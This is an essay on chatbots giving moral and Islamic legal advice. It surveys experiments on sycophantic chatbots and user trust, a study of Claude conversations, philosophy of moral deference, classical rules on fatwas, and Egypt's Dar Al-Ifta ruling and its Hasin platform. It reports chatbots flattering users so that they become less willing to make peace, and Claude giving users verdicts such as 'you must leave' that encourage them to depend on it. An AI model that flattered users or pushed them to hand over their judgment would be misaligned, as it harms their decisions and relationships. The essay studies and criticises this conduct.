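The percentages compare people who got the flattering replies with people who got the other kind. Repairing the conflict meant apologising, taking the initiative to improve things or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

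The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, but a 10% drop in willingness to make peace would matter if it applied to millions of quarrels. Nobody knew who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some people who became surer of themselves may have been right. Cheng and colleagues also compared the flattering chatbot with one that withheld its approval, not with having no chatbot, so part of the difference may be because the less flattering one made people readier to apologise. They measured what people said they would do and did not check who apologised.

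### Trust without authority

People say they follow advice from chatbots on personal matters. In a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of this group said they had followed its advice. The figure was over 60% even for advice the researchers' software had classed as high-stakes.

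In the control group, whose members chatted with GPT-4o about their hobbies, 59.5% also reported following its advice, so asking about a real problem raised the figure by only about 16 percentage points. Some of the advice was probably also what people already planned to do. Giving GPT-4o the participant's personal details raised the share who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, so a chatbot with a long memory of its user may have more influence than one without. The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies.

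In the donation study, Maier and colleagues found that participants rated the chatbot 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers, and more rational and convincing by similar margins. This is partly because the advisers were strangers recruited online who wrote about 65 words per conversation, whereas the chatbot wrote 525 and was far more likely to give reasons. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people would compare a chatbot with a trusted friend or a learned mufti. Although participants trusted the chatbot more, they did not donate more or less because of it.

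Advice can also change people's judgments when they don't see the adviser as much of a moral authority. In their second experiment, Krügel and colleagues asked the participants who had followed the advice to rate the moral authority of its source from 0 to 6. When the advice came with an argument, ChatGPT scored 2.79 and an unnamed "moral advisor" scored 3.19. Yet people found the same advice more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT, at 4.31 compared with 3.79.

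A user can deny that a chatbot has any moral authority and still adopt its judgment because the answer sounds right. This is a particular problem for fatwas. Al-Sam'ani made the duty to follow a fatwa depend on the asker's feeling that it is sound, but he assumed that the asker had already found a qualified mufti. A chatbot's user may feel that an answer is sound without having consulted one.

People seem more willing to let AI check whether others obey a moral rule than to let it make the moral decision. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment with 302 people in which the average preference for AI was 46.9 for checking and 34.5 for deciding. Opinions varied so widely that the two groups overlapped a great deal. When asked why, 52% of the decision group mentioned that moral situations are too emotional, subjective or complex for a machine, while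 35% of the checking group mentioned that AI has no selfish motives.

Users don't always look for an adviser who agrees with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. Suppose a mother who cares most about her family asks whether to take a promotion that would leave her less time with her children. One adviser tells her to refuse because her children need her. The second also tells her to refuse, but because refusing keeps her free for a bigger job later. The third tells her to accept because the money will help her look after her children.

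Participants chose the last kind of adviser, which appealed to their values but recommended the opposite decision, 40% of the time. This was a modest preference, since random choice among three advisers would give 33%. The researchers inferred from a questionnaire which decision each person's values favoured, and they may sometimes have been wrong, since a mother who puts family first may still have wanted the promotion. For new tasks, participants chose none of the advisers 12% of the time when they would only consult one, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf. Evidently, many people who would listen to an AI system's opinion don't want it to decide for them.

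### Verdicts and permission in real conversations

Experiments show how a chatbot's advice can affect study participants. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines what users ask for on their own, using 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers, some of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that were not their own, or act against their values.

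Nobody could read so many private conversations, so AI models classified them. A small model first discarded plainly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each risk. For moral judgment, the rating is mild if a user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion and moderate if they regularly ask it for verdicts, such as whether they are a good person. It is severe if they systematically hand over moral judgment and say, for instance, that they trust only Claude's ethical guidance.

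Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe cases involving moral judgments or actions were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

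In the moral cases, users asked "am I wrong", "does he love me" and "did I handle it correctly", sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users "you must leave". Users seldom objected. Some also asked permission for everyday decisions, with phrases like "can I" and "may I", and addressed Claude as "Master" or "guru". Part of this was role play, and the classifier also picked up conversations in which the user was Claude's master. When users treated Claude as an authority, they most often cast it as an expert or mentor.

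Sharma and colleagues call what they measured "disempowerment potential", because a conversation can show that harm could happen but rarely shows that it did. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret over a message Claude had drafted, and found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations and adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. They found no case in this sample in which a user had clearly taken on a moral judgment that was not their own. Such cases may still have occurred, since a woman who leaves her husband because of what Claude said and regrets it a year later is unlikely to return to the same conversation to say so.

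The ratings also don't measure whether Claude's verdicts were right. If a husband checks his wife's phone and times her shopping, "you must leave" may be good advice, and van Nuenen criticised other models for hardly ever giving it. Sharma and colleagues would count a habit of asking for such verdicts as a risk whether the verdicts were good or bad, because they hold that people must discover their values for themselves. A believer who practises taqlid would not accept that as a general rule, because he thinks God has settled what is right and a mufti can tell him. Sharma and colleagues do allow that deference is not harmful in itself, and mention patients who defer to doctors.

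The rates are rough. The classifier's rating was within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" rating counts as agreeing with a "severe" one. When true cases are rarer than one in a thousand, a few false alarms can distort the rate. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise and expect them to differ for other companies' chatbots.

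They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than the average. Those in which users had visibly acted or made judgments against their own values got a lower share, probably because many of them contained expressions of regret. Users therefore tended to like having a verdict but dislike the results once they noticed them. A company that trains its models on immediate ratings would mostly learn that users liked having the verdict.

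### Do Muslim users take the answer as a fatwa?

These studies did not examine whether religious users take an answer as information or as a ruling. Ahmad's survey of Islamic chatbots summarises two studies that come closer. In one, students enjoyed using chatbots for religious education, but their teachers were wary of handing authority to machines. In the other, Indonesians used Islamic chatbots on WhatsApp for informal learning, though the answers tended to oversimplify. People may use a chatbot for information when they are learning about religion, but take the same chatbot's answer as a ruling when they ask whether they are still married.

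Most people in Tsourlaki's survey wanted to know whether a computer had written a fatwa, so many would probably treat a computer's fatwa somewhat differently from a person's. But the survey asked about attitudes, which may not predict how much a fatwa would influence them. Krügel's participants rated ChatGPT's authority lower than a human advisor's, yet its advice swayed them almost as much.

A service's design may influence how users understand its answers. According to Ahmad, SheikhGPT presents itself as a virtual scholar that gives rulings and explanations, but it provides little information about its sources. ChatILM, from the website IslamiCity, cites the Quran and hadith and presents its answers as something other than fatwas. Someone who asks both services whether an inhaler breaks the fast might get nearly the same answer, but it would seem to come from a sheikh in one case and a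 reference tool in the other.

Interviewers could learn more by asking about a particular answer than by asking what people think of chatbots. They could ask a user what she did after reading the answer, whether she would feel she had sinned by ignoring it, and what she would do if her imam disagreed with it. If she skipped a day's fast because of the answer and never thought to check it, she used it as a fatwa, even if she doesn't call it one.

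### Do labels, warnings and reasons reduce reliance?

Developers often respond to these worries by telling users they are talking to an AI system. Krügel and colleagues tested such a label twice by attributing the same advice to either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". The table shows the share of participants who approved of pushing the stranger off the bridge after advice for and against it.

| Experiment | From a "moral advisor" | From ChatGPT |
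|---|---|---|
| First, with argument | 72% and 17% (gap 55) | 63% and 25% (gap 38) |
| Second, with argument | 75% and 18% (gap 57) | 70% and 27% (gap 43) |
| Second, without argument | 78% and 19% (gap 59) | 77% and 23% (gap 54) |

Krügel and colleagues conclude that telling participants that the advice came from ChatGPT made almost no difference, though their figures suggest that it may have reduced the advice's influence, at most slightly. The measured influence was smaller in all three comparisons, and in the first experiment the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance. In the dilemma about switching tracks, however, the label made no noticeable difference.

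In their experiment with 801 people, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether replies were labelled as written by a person or by an AI system. Flattering replies had much the same effect under either label, and a warm, human-like style made no significant difference. The effect was stronger among people who considered the adviser objective. If users think of machines as impartial, labelling an answer "written by AI" could lead some of them to give it more weight.

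Users can be told the source of an answer and also warned to treat it with caution, but a warning does not guarantee that they will hold back from following it. Luettgau and colleagues told all their participants to treat GPT-4o's advice with caution, and three quarters of those who had discussed a problem still reported following it. Because every participant received the warning, the trial cannot show whether it reduced how often people followed the advice.

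Krügel and colleagues found that people followed advice just as readily when it came without an argument. But *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI system had justified badly. Both results can be true, because a bad argument gives people something to object to. If so, a chatbot that shows its reasoning gives users a chance to reject poor advice, provided they can recognise a poor argument. Most people who ask for a fatwa cannot judge an argument from hadith, but they can check simpler things, such as whether the scholar in a linked video holds the view that the chatbot attributes to him.

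None of these experiments tested the safeguards that matter most for religious questions: citing a source, admitting uncertainty and stating that the answer is not a fatwa. Researchers could test each safeguard by giving users an answer to an ordinary question about fasting or inheritance, either with or without it, and recording whether they acted on the answer, checked it or asked a mufti.

A test of disclaimers should include some wrong answers, on matters where a mistake does no harm and the researchers can correct it the same day. A useful disclaimer would make people check the wrong answers more often than the right ones. If it made them doubt every answer equally, some would reject sound advice and ask someone who knows less.

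## Is it reasonable to accept a moral ruling from a machine?

Suppose a chatbot gives good moral advice and a user follows it without working out why it is good. Some philosophers think she has fallen short, and would think so even if the advice had come from a wise friend. This is moral deference, which means believing or doing something because someone else judges it right, without seeing the reasons oneself. Jurists who accept taqlid think most people should defer on most points of religious law, but expect them to choose carefully whom they follow.

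Most of the arguments can be tested on one case from *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012). Anna, a journalist, is about to leave for a dangerous region. Her family will be extremely worried if she tells them where she is going, but she fears that dodging their questions would be lying. In the paper, she asks a friend whose judgment she trusts. Suppose she asks a chatbot instead, and it replies that she may keep her destination to herself but may not say she is going somewhere safe.

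### Why does moral deference seem odd?

Anna could also ask the chatbot which airlines fly to the region. If she believed the answer without checking, she might be careless, but nobody would think worse of her character. The philosopher Sarah McGrath asks why the moral question should be any different. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* presents this as a puzzle for moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts whatever anyone thinks about them. In steps, the argument is:

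1. If there are moral facts, and some are hard to discover, some people are probably better than others at discovering them.
2. Deferring to those people should then seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer.
3. It does seem stranger.
4. Realists therefore have to explain the difference, or the puzzle counts against their view.

Among theories that reject moral facts, only the simplest easily explain why accepting moral rulings from others seems odd. If "that would be lying" just expresses a feeling, Anna cannot get that feeling from a chatbot. But Sliwa objects that these simple theories cannot make sense of moral disagreement, and that more sophisticated ones let people accept moral norms from others, which leaves the oddity unexplained.

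*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* traces the suspicion to people's more ordinary sense that it is odd to defer to someone no better placed than they are. If the chatbot understands lying about as well as Anna does, she has no more reason to adopt its view than to keep her own. On this explanation, it would not seem odd for her to defer to a machine that was clearly better than she is at such questions.

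### Right answers without understanding

Alison Hills thinks something would still be missing. In *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013), she discusses "pure" moral testimony, which gives a verdict without reasons. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who trusts a moral verdict can come to know that an act is right without understanding why.
2. Understanding why consists of abilities, such as explaining the reasons in one's own words and reaching the right conclusion in a similar case. People develop these through practice and cannot usually acquire them by being told an answer.
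3. An action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right.
4. Someone who merely defers may therefore do the right thing, but her action lacks moral worth and she falls short of full virtue.

Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give the right change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. Hills adds a third, who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but in her view his action, like the self-interested shopkeeper's, has no moral worth.

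Anna's case supports the second step. Suppose she follows the advice, and a week later her mother says on the phone, "At least you're nowhere near the fighting." The chatbot told Anna she could keep quiet about her destination. If that is all she knows, she will probably say nothing. If she understands that lying is wrong partly because it leaves people with a false belief they would rely on, she will see that silence would now leave her mother with such a belief. Chatbots usually give reasons, so she may have read this explanation. But following someone else's explanation is only the first of the six abilities Hills lists.

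The third step is weaker. Anna asked because she did not want to deceive her family, which seems a creditable reason for what she then did. Julia Markovits, whose view Hills discusses, makes a similar point about a patient who takes a medicine because a doctor recommends it. Hills answers that the doctor responds to facts about the medicine, while the patient responds only to the doctor. This difference seems to show that the doctor has more expertise, not that the patient acted less well.

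Hills also reports Howell's objection that deference leaves a person's feelings at odds with their beliefs. Anna might know that she must not claim to be safe, yet feel no reluctance to comfort her crying mother with that lie. Hills doubts that this is a problem for deference in particular, because people who work out an answer for themselves can also fail to care about it. The right feeling may also develop after a person defers.

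In an earlier paper that Sliwa quotes, Hills wrote that for mature adults, refusing to think through moral questions is "unacceptable". By 2013 she held that trusting moral testimony is usually less than ideal but not always wrong. Someone who cannot stop at one glass of wine, she argues, should not try to copy a temperate person who drinks one, and someone with poor moral judgment may likewise do better to follow advice. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) adds that even if understanding is better than knowledge, people would not necessarily understand more by ignoring reliable testimony.

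### The case for taking someone's word

Sliwa argues that accepting a moral judgment on someone's word is not wrong in itself. People often ask friends for moral advice. An engaged couple might ask whether it would be fair to request more money from the richer set of parents, or a schoolgirl might ask whether her friends' pranks have become bullying. There is nothing wrong with taking such advice, and taking it often means accepting the friend's moral judgment on their word.

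Hills distinguished advice from testimony because people examine advice critically and decide for themselves whether to accept it. Sliwa replies that critical reflection can lead a person away from the right answer. Anna has a motive to conclude that silence is acceptable, because it would spare her a painful conversation. If her friend tells her she must be open and she keeps thinking about it, she may talk herself out of that answer.

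This benefit depends on an adviser who does not share the asker's bias, but chatbots tend to agree with the user. If Anna's message shows that she hopes to say nothing, the chatbot may repeat her bias with better arguments. Sliwa's defence therefore supports consulting a chatbot only so far as its answer doesn't depend on what the user wants to hear.

Sliwa also explains why some cases of deference look bad. In one, a man calls a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save a drowning child. People are disturbed that he doesn't know the answer, but given that he doesn't, he is right to ask. In another, a woman decides that eating meat is wrong because a friend says so. Her mistake is to trust one person on a question that divides thoughtful people, like someone who decides whether a disputed Monet is authentic by asking only one of the experts who disagree about it. In a third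 case, Maria has so little confidence that she lets her husband make all her moral decisions. Sliwa thinks Maria is no longer taking advice, because advice leaves the decision with the person who asked. Users who ask Claude's permission for everyday choices may be in her position.

The point about controversy also limits what a chatbot can settle, since AI models often disagree about everyday dilemmas.

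David Enoch goes further than Sliwa and argues that deference can be a duty. According to the abstract of *A Defense Of Moral Deference* (Enoch, 2014), people must, other things being equal, minimise their risk of doing wrong, and following someone with better moral judgment sometimes reduces that risk. So deferring is sometimes required, and may even be admirable.

Suppose Anna answers questions like hers correctly 70% of the time and the chatbot 85% of the time. If she follows it, her risk of acting wrongly falls from 30% to 15%, and on Enoch's argument she would need a good reason not to. The argument is strong if the figures are right. But nobody has figures like these for questions about honesty in families, because there is no agreed list of correct answers to mark the chatbot against. Until there is better evidence of the chatbot's moral reliability, Enoch's premises do not imply that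 Anna should follow it.

### Should an expert's view replace one's own or add to it?

If Anna did have good evidence that the chatbot was more reliable, she would still have to decide what to do with her own opinion. Linda Zagzebski holds that when people recognize an authority on a subject, its verdict should replace their own reasons, which philosophers call preemption. The alternative is the total evidence view, which holds that people should weigh the verdict heavily alongside their other reasons.

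Zagzebski and Joseph Raz support replacement with an argument from track records. Suppose Anna and the chatbot each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, with the success rates above, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 36 questions, and the chatbot will be right on 25 or 26 of those. If Anna trusts her own judgment in a third of the disagreements, chosen no better than at random, she will get about 80 answers right, compared with 85 if she always defers to the chatbot.

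Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects replacement for AI systems, arguing that three standard objections to it become stronger when the expert is a machine:

- An authority can overlook something the layperson knows. A system that usually outperforms people looks infallible, so users assume it has already considered whatever they know.
- Deference can trap people in a community that has gone wrong. A human expert may hesitate or contradict himself, while an AI system gives fewer signs that something is amiss and may also influence what else its users read.
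- People who set aside their own reasons need something in their place. A doctor who adopts an opaque system's diagnosis has given up her own reasoning without gaining the system's.

Lange argues that users should defer to the system by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference if the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have relevant information that the system plausibly didn't consider. Experts who watch for these exceptions also keep the skills they need to catch mistakes. Similarly, Hills argues that people lose the chance to develop moral understanding if they never practise.

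The best reply is that the two views differ less than they seem to. A defender of replacement can accept the first three exceptions, since each gives a reason to doubt that the system is the better authority on the question. Only the fourth lets users weigh their own reasons against the ruling of a system they still accept as an authority. The track record argument shows that this helps them only if they can tell in which disagreements the system is likely to be wrong.

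Anna's own view should count for more than usual when she knows something relevant that the chatbot doesn't. Suppose that after her last trip she promised her family always to tell them where she was going, and she forgot to mention this to the chatbot. If she had such information in ten of the 36 disagreements and was right in eight of them, overruling the chatbot in just those ten would raise the number of right answers from 85 to 91. It would be simplest to tell the chatbot about the promise and ask again, which Lange also recommends.

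The fourth exception is worth having, but it should cover cases where the system lacked information, not cases where someone merely dislikes its answer. The first exception matters more here. Lange thinks that few current systems qualify as authorities, and that tools for reading medical scans come closest because they do one job that hospitals can check. No comparable check has shown that a chatbot is reliable on Anna's problem. Researchers can, however, compare a chatbot's answers about what the Shafi'i school requires of travellers with reference books.

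### The duties of someone who practises taqlid

*The Etiquettes of a Fatwā* requires anyone who is not a mufti to follow one on the points of law he asks about. Under this practice, known as taqlid, a lack of understanding is not considered a personal failing, but the asker must make an effort to find the right person. Al-Nawawi says that some early Muslims travelled for days and nights over a single question.

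Deferring to a ruling is easier to accept on some questions than on others. A decent adult cannot work out by reflection whether an inhaler breaks the Ramadan fast, because the answer depends on texts and on methods for reading them. Most adults can think about whether they are deceiving their mother. Islamic law also has rulings on lying, but a believer could follow a mufti on the inhaler and still agree with Hills that Anna should try to see for herself why lying is wrong.

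Before asking for a ruling, a layperson has to know that the mufti is qualified. A reputation for learning or a teaching post is not enough. One later Shafi'i held that being famous as a mufti is not enough either, because the public can spread a reputation that began in fraud. Al-Nawawi thought that too strict. In his view, if a man is well known as a qualified mufti and people trust his piety, his giving fatwas is evidence that he is entitled to, presumably because a pious man would not risk it otherwise. A chatbot's readiness to answer is not evidence that it is qualified, because a chatbot has no piety to restrain it and will usually answer whether or not it is competent.

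When several qualified muftis are available, most Shafi'is let the asker consult whichever he likes, because ranking scholars is beyond ordinary people. Ibn Surayj and al-Qaffal disagreed, reasoning that anybody can at least ask around. Ibn al-Salah took a middle position, in which the asker need not search for the best mufti but must follow the best one if he already knows who that is. If one mufti is more learned and another more scrupulous, the asker should follow the more learned. By the same reasoning, if a user knows that only one of two services checks its inheritance sums with a calculator, he should not choose the other because it is friendlier.

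Suppose one mufti tells a man that his inhaler has broken his fast and another tells him it has not. Al-Nawawi lists five opinions on what he should do:

1. Follow the stricter answer, and make up the day.
2. Follow the more lenient one.
3. Follow the more learned and careful mufti.
4. Ask a third mufti, and follow the answer he agrees with.
5. Follow whichever he chooses.

Ibn al-Salah combined several of these into a procedure. The man should follow the better mufti if he can tell who that is, and otherwise ask a third. If he can't, and the dispute is over whether something is forbidden, he should avoid it. He may choose freely only when everything else is equal. Al-Nawawi considered the last three opinions on the list defensible and the fifth the strongest, because a layperson has to follow a qualified scholar and does so whichever of the two he picks.

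That reasoning does not apply to two chatbots that disagree, because it assumes that both advisers are qualified. Asking a third chatbot is also less useful than asking a third mufti. Chatbots trained on much of the same text can repeat the same error, so the third chatbot's agreement with one of the others may add little evidence.

The manuals restrict requests for reasons more than Hills would like. Al-Nawawi reports that a layperson should not demand the mufti's proof, though he may ask for it on another occasion or after accepting the fatwa. Al-Sam'ani allowed the layperson to ask, and required the mufti to state the evidence if it was decisive. If it was not, the mufti could decline, because a layperson would struggle to follow his reasoning. A chatbot's user can ask for reasons without seeming rude, and can keep asking until she understands them. Using a chatbot this way could make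 her less dependent on it.

Al-Nawawi also says that if someone can find nobody, in his own town or elsewhere, to tell him the ruling, he has no obligation in the matter and God will not hold his choice against him. Few people with a telephone are in that position, but the rule weakens the argument that a doubtful ruling is always better than none, because a believer who cannot find a qualified source does not sin by failing to follow an unqualified one.

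### Does a ruling need someone who can answer for it?

Another objection, separate from reliability, is that a ruling needs someone who is answerable for it. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, develops a version of this from Robert Brandom's philosophy of language. On Brandom's account, a speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment. Others can challenge the assertion and ask for reasons, and a speaker who cannot defend it loses standing. Fenoglio argues that a language model takes on no commitments. Its output can be wrong, but the model is not at fault for the error as a person is for a false promise. People decide whether the output is correct and bear the consequences of using it.

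Fenoglio does not expect better models to change this, because standing is a position a community gives its members, not an ability a test could detect. More fluent models only make it easier to forget that nobody has made a commitment. But he leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems standing.

If Anna's brother later accuses her of deceiving the family, she can repeat the chatbot's reasons, but she cannot send him to argue with the chatbot. If her friend had given the advice, she could have sent him to the friend, who would have had to defend it or admit that it was bad.

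Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, give a more generous account of what machines can do. They start from John Rawls's idea that a person, for political purposes, is someone with two moral powers. The first is a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand, apply and act from principles of justice. The second is a conception of what is good in life. They argue that neither power requires consciousness. Acting from a principle, rather than just in line with it, would mean keeping to it reliably even when breaking it would be advantageous, and researchers can test this more easily in a machine than in a human.

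Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think leading models already show "considerable normative competence". They say the models can explain the main moral theories, pick out what matters in a new case, and judge more consistently than most people when the wording changes. They also cite research by Kilov and colleagues, in which readers rated models' moral reasoning as equal to people's or better when a case made the morally important facts clear, and as worse when it did not. A private question like Anna's often leaves those facts unclear, because the user doesn't know which ones matter.

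Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think current systems are persons, or that future ones will be unless developers set out to build them that way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more sceptical, even about the systems' competence. Good moral answers are evidence of understanding and concern in a human being, but they may not be in a language model, partly because the same model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks and has no stable one of its own.

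The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because competence is different from standing. Enoch's argument requires only competence. If a machine's moral judgments were reliable enough, it would be reasonable for Anna to believe them, just as she believes a thermometer, even though the machine had made no commitments. But she would not have an adviser with a duty to explain the advice, correct it and accept blame for it.

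The manuals suggest that an adviser need not always be available to answer questions or retract a ruling. Al-Nawawi lets people follow a dead jurist because schools do not die with their founders. He compares this to a judge using the testimony of a witness who died before the verdict. No one can question a dead jurist or make him retract, but he committed himself to his position while he was alive, other scholars could attack what he wrote, and his school still defends it. A chatbot can therefore rely on his standing when it accurately reports his position. If it composes a new ruling, it has no one's standing to rely on unless a person or an institution adopts the ruling as its own.

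### Who pays for a wrong ruling?

Accountability also has practical requirements. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) lists some, including a duty to answer for one's conduct, proper records, and rules about sanctions and remedies. Of these, the remedy matters most when a ruling has cost somebody money.

Suppose a chatbot divides the estate of the man who left a daughter, a maternal half-brother and an uncle, and wrongly gives the uncle's 120,000 riyals to the half-brother, who loses the money in a failed business before anyone notices the mistake. For an error this clear, Abu Ishaq al-Isfarayini would make a mufti pay only if he was qualified, while Hanbali jurists would make him pay only if he was unqualified.

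In *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā*, al-Nawawi doubted Abu Ishaq's rule and suggests two other ways to decide whether anyone owes compensation after a person acts on a fatwa. Jurists could extend the rules on deception in cases of stolen property and marriage. The translator's notes give the examples of a man who sells goods he has seized and a person who hides infertility until after the wedding. Alternatively, jurists could hold that nobody owes compensation, because a fatwa compels no one and the asker chose to act on it.

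If the chatbot counts as unqualified, Abu Ishaq's rule frees the service from liability. That seems fair if a family relied on a general chatbot that had told them to check with a mufti, but unfair if the service had introduced itself as a scholar. The service also escapes liability under the rule that a fatwa compels nobody, but a person who cannot judge the answer has little choice about following it. The Hanbali rule, applied strictly, would make a company liable even if its users ignored every warning.

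Al-Nawawi's comparison with deception handles the difference best, because it focuses on what the service led people to believe. A company that presents its chatbot as a sheikh, or hides a known error rate in inheritance cases, resembles the seller who conceals that the goods are not his. The comparison doesn't apply to a company whose search tool shows passages with a plain notice that it gives no rulings. However, a company may sincerely believe that its system is reliable and still have tested it badly, so careless firms would escape liability unless the law added a duty to test.

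More than one party may have encouraged the family to rely on the answer. One company trained the model, another built the service, and a religious body may have approved it. Fenoglio holds that responsibility stays with the people who endorse and deploy a system, but that principle doesn't settle how to divide it among them. The family would naturally claim against the service first, because it chose to offer rulings on estates and could have added a calculator. The service could then recover part of the money from the model's developer if the developer had misrepresented what the model could do. A religious body that approved the service without examining it would have failed at the one task people trusted it to do.

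Legislators could instead make the AI system a legal person, as companies already are. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) describes one rationale for this, which is that legal personality is a convenient fiction that simplifies responsibility and trade. The family would know whom to sue. But a system with no money could not repay 120,000 riyals, so the law would have to require its owners to fund or insure it. Otherwise, legal personality would mainly protect the people who sold the system.

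## What do religious authorities allow, and how are approved systems built?

Several religious bodies have now said what believers may do with an AI system's answers. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta has forbidden Muslims to rely on AI applications for fatwas, but it has also built its own AI fatwa platform.

Official statements on this subject are easy to misread because they address different people. An authority may tell people seeking a ruling not to act on a machine's answer. It may deny that a machine can be a mufti without saying whether people are allowed to consult the machine as they would a book. Or it may let scholars use AI in their research without saying what ordinary people are allowed to do.

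### Egypt's ban and its reasons

Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, ruled on 22 September 2025 that Islamic law does not permit anyone to rely on AI applications to obtain a fatwa. His ruling, *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas* (Dar Al-Ifta, fatwa number 8784), was a reply to someone who often put religious questions to such applications.

Ayyad reasons that AI is lawful in itself and that using it is as good or bad as the purpose it serves. He treats fatwas differently because, he says, experience has shown that AI applications' answers may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings. He adds that the applications follow no sound method, cannot identify which sources carry authority, and cannot assess the information they receive or the conclusions they produce. He also quotes al-Qarafi's warning against applying rulings based on custom after the custom has changed.

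Ayyad concludes that no current application matches the flexibility of a fully trained human mufti. The Arabic original, *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء*, says that no such program exists "so far".

All these reasons concern what AI applications can do, so they could stop applying if the applications improve. Some already apply less to a system that searches approved texts and shows where each answer came from. Ayyad cites the maxim that a ruling stands or falls with its cause. He uses it to explain why AI is lawful for good purposes, but it also supports reading his own ban as provisional. If the cause of the ban is that the applications are unreliable, it would not cover a reliable one.

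Another ground in the same fatwa would still apply however capable machines became. Ayyad repeats the manuals' conditions of faith, uprightness and legal responsibility, and cites Ibn al-Salah for the rule that nobody may rely on a person who lacks them, even one capable of ijtihad. In his conclusion, however, he mentions only knowledge, flexibility and attention to circumstances. A later Grand Mufti could therefore let people rely on a good system without calling it a mufti, by treating it as a way to reach a human mufti's fatwa.

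In an undated article, *Resolving Family Issues*, Ayyad gives more weight to the lasting objection, that AI does not bear a mufti's responsibility or the religious accountability that comes with a ruling. He states this without qualification, but says only that AI does not "necessarily" have a complete grasp of the asker's circumstances. The wording suggests that he expects machines to understand more in time but not to become accountable.

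The article also shows how narrow the ban is. Ayyad wants parents to teach teenagers that asking an AI system a religious question is not necessarily wrong, provided they then take serious matters to a qualified person. He recommends AI for finding sources, learning basic concepts, getting past a language barrier and working out what to ask a scholar, but he forbids relying on its answers. The office's separate ban on using AI to interpret the Quran is similarly limited. *Egypt's Dar al-Ifta bans AI for Quran interpretation*, published by Middle East AI News, reports that it covers people who rely "independently or entirely" on AI.

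Ayyad gives another reason for caution about family questions, one that would remain even if chatbots were more accurate. A question about divorce may follow years of quarrels or money trouble, and the couple may need help reconciling before anyone states a ruling. He cites the Quran's instruction to appoint an arbiter from each spouse's family when a marriage is in danger. A chatbot that immediately and correctly told a wife that the divorce counted could still have given the wrong kind of help.

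Mustafa Abdel Karim, who sits on the Grand Mufti's advisory committee, took a stricter position on Egyptian television. According to the news site Veto (July 2026), he said that even an AI system that reports the jurists' opinions correctly is not fit to choose between them or to give a fatwa, because it does not understand the asker's situation. He would let researchers use it but not let it serve the public as a mufti. Because his objection applies even to an accurate system, better scores on tests of legal knowledge would not answer it, though prompting askers for the relevant details of their situation might answer part of it.

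### Hasin, Dar Al-Ifta's own platform

Dar Al-Ifta's platform is called Hasin ("fortified"). Al-Shorouk reported on 24 October 2026 that it holds 10 million fatwas and 30 million entries on religious law and language. A day earlier, the newspaper Youm7 had reported that the platform would officially launch within two days, following a decision of the office's eleventh international conference. But in a 26 November column, Hisham Rabie (2026) wrote that the office was still preparing to launch the Hasin app, so little is probably known yet about how it works with real users.

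Ayyad told Youm7 on 23 November that the collection includes Dar Al-Ifta's own fatwas as well as indexed entries from the books of the four Sunni schools and works on the Quran, hadith, legal theory and Arabic. He said that Hasin links every answer to its source so that researchers can trace it, and that it is meant for the general public as well as researchers and specialists. The Abou El Enein foundation, a charity, paid a considerable part of Hasin's startup costs.

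These features respond to several complaints in fatwa 8784. An application that answers from approved texts draws on some authoritative sources, and one that names them lets other people check its conclusions. But ten million fatwas is more than 400 times the size of Askimam.org's archive. A collection that large must contain opposite answers to many questions, and it probably includes a fatwa permitting almost anything a user might want. Users would need to know whether Hasin gives Dar Al-Ifta's own position when muftis disagree, lists the positions, or picks whichever fatwa most resembles the question.

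It is less clear whether a mufti approves each answer. Youm7 reported on 24 November that, according to Ayyad, Hasin's answers gain approval when a scholarly reviewer signs the content. This could mean that a scholar reads every reply before the user sees it, which would make the fatwa the reviewer's own. It could also mean that scholars signed the stored fatwas beforehand and the software chooses among them, in which case nobody has judged whether the fatwa fits the person who asked.

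Rabie writes that some questions may need special study or referral to specialists, but he does not specify which ones or name any subject that Hasin refuses. He says a religious question should not get a truncated answer or a general ruling that ignores the details.

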